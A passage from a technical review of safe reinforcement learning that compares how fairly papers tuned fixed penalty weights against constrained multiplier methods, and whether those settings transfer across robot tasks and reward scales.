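| Tessler and colleagues, robots | 4, including zero | 1 |
| Hu and colleagues | 8 | 1 |
| Roy and colleagues | Up to 343 combinations | Unstated number of preliminary tests |
| Ramirez and colleagues, probability task | 20 | 20 |
| *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* | 6 | Several limits with 4 step sizes |

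The right-hand column counts only what the papers report, so an entry of 1 may leave out earlier trials. Even in the last row, the penalty and the multiplier were chosen by different rules. The chosen penalty was the value with the fewest violations, while the chosen multiplier setting had the fewest violations among those that solved the task. A penalty so heavy that the agent stops trying to do the task could be chosen under the first rule but not the second. The sweep also included the cost limit, which made the limit another setting to tune instead of a statement of how much harm is acceptable.

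Trying more weights doesn't guarantee a fair test if they are badly spaced. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its own method with penalties of 1 and 1,000 for leaving a safe region, keeping all other settings at the values used for its method. At a weight of 1 the delivery robot picks A, and at 1,000 it stays home, so a test using only those two weights would miss B. The paper does help the penalty method, though, by starting its flying robot from a policy that could already follow a path.

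Constrained methods can also receive unequal treatment among themselves, as when Belouadah and colleagues adjusted only their own method by type of task.

Kwon and colleagues' comparison, which tests agents that adapt to unseen tasks, is the fairest on tuning because they used one sweep of eight values to set both the fixed weight and the ceiling for the adaptive one. The adaptive weight peaked at between 25% and 46% of that ceiling on average, so the ceiling probably had little direct effect, although it also set the step size. The sweep also took little compute, because each value needed a new test but no new training run.

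### Reusing both settings without retuning

The number of tuning runs for one task doesn't show how well a weight or a budget works on other tasks without retuning. Tessler and colleagues come closest to testing this. They kept each fixed weight the same across six robots, along with the 25% torque limit and the multiplier's starting value of zero and learning rate of 0.0000005.

If any violation counts as a miss, four of the six robots met the limit with the weight of 0.1, five with the weight of 100 and three with the multiplier. The multiplier missed by at most 1.7 percentage points, while the weight of 0.1 missed by almost 8 points on Swimmer. The multiplier also led to more reward than the weight of 0.1 on four robots, and the weight of 100 met the limit mostly by keeping the robots from doing much. The budget therefore transferred better than the fixed weights if small violations are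 tolerable, and worse otherwise.

The multiplier's settings did not transfer to the paper's other experiment, a simulated Mars rover that has to avoid rocks. Tessler and colleagues started the multiplier at 0.6 there and used a learning rate 50 times larger. They describe their method as invariant to the scale of the reward, but they did not test it with rescaled rewards. Stooke and colleagues did test multipliers with rescaled rewards, but they did not include fixed weights in the test.

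No published study appears to have tuned one penalty weight and one cost budget with the same number of runs, then reused both unchanged across reward scales and tasks. Testing two methods on three reward scales and four tasks with ten seeds would take only 240 runs after the initial tuning, about a tenth of what Spoor and colleagues used.
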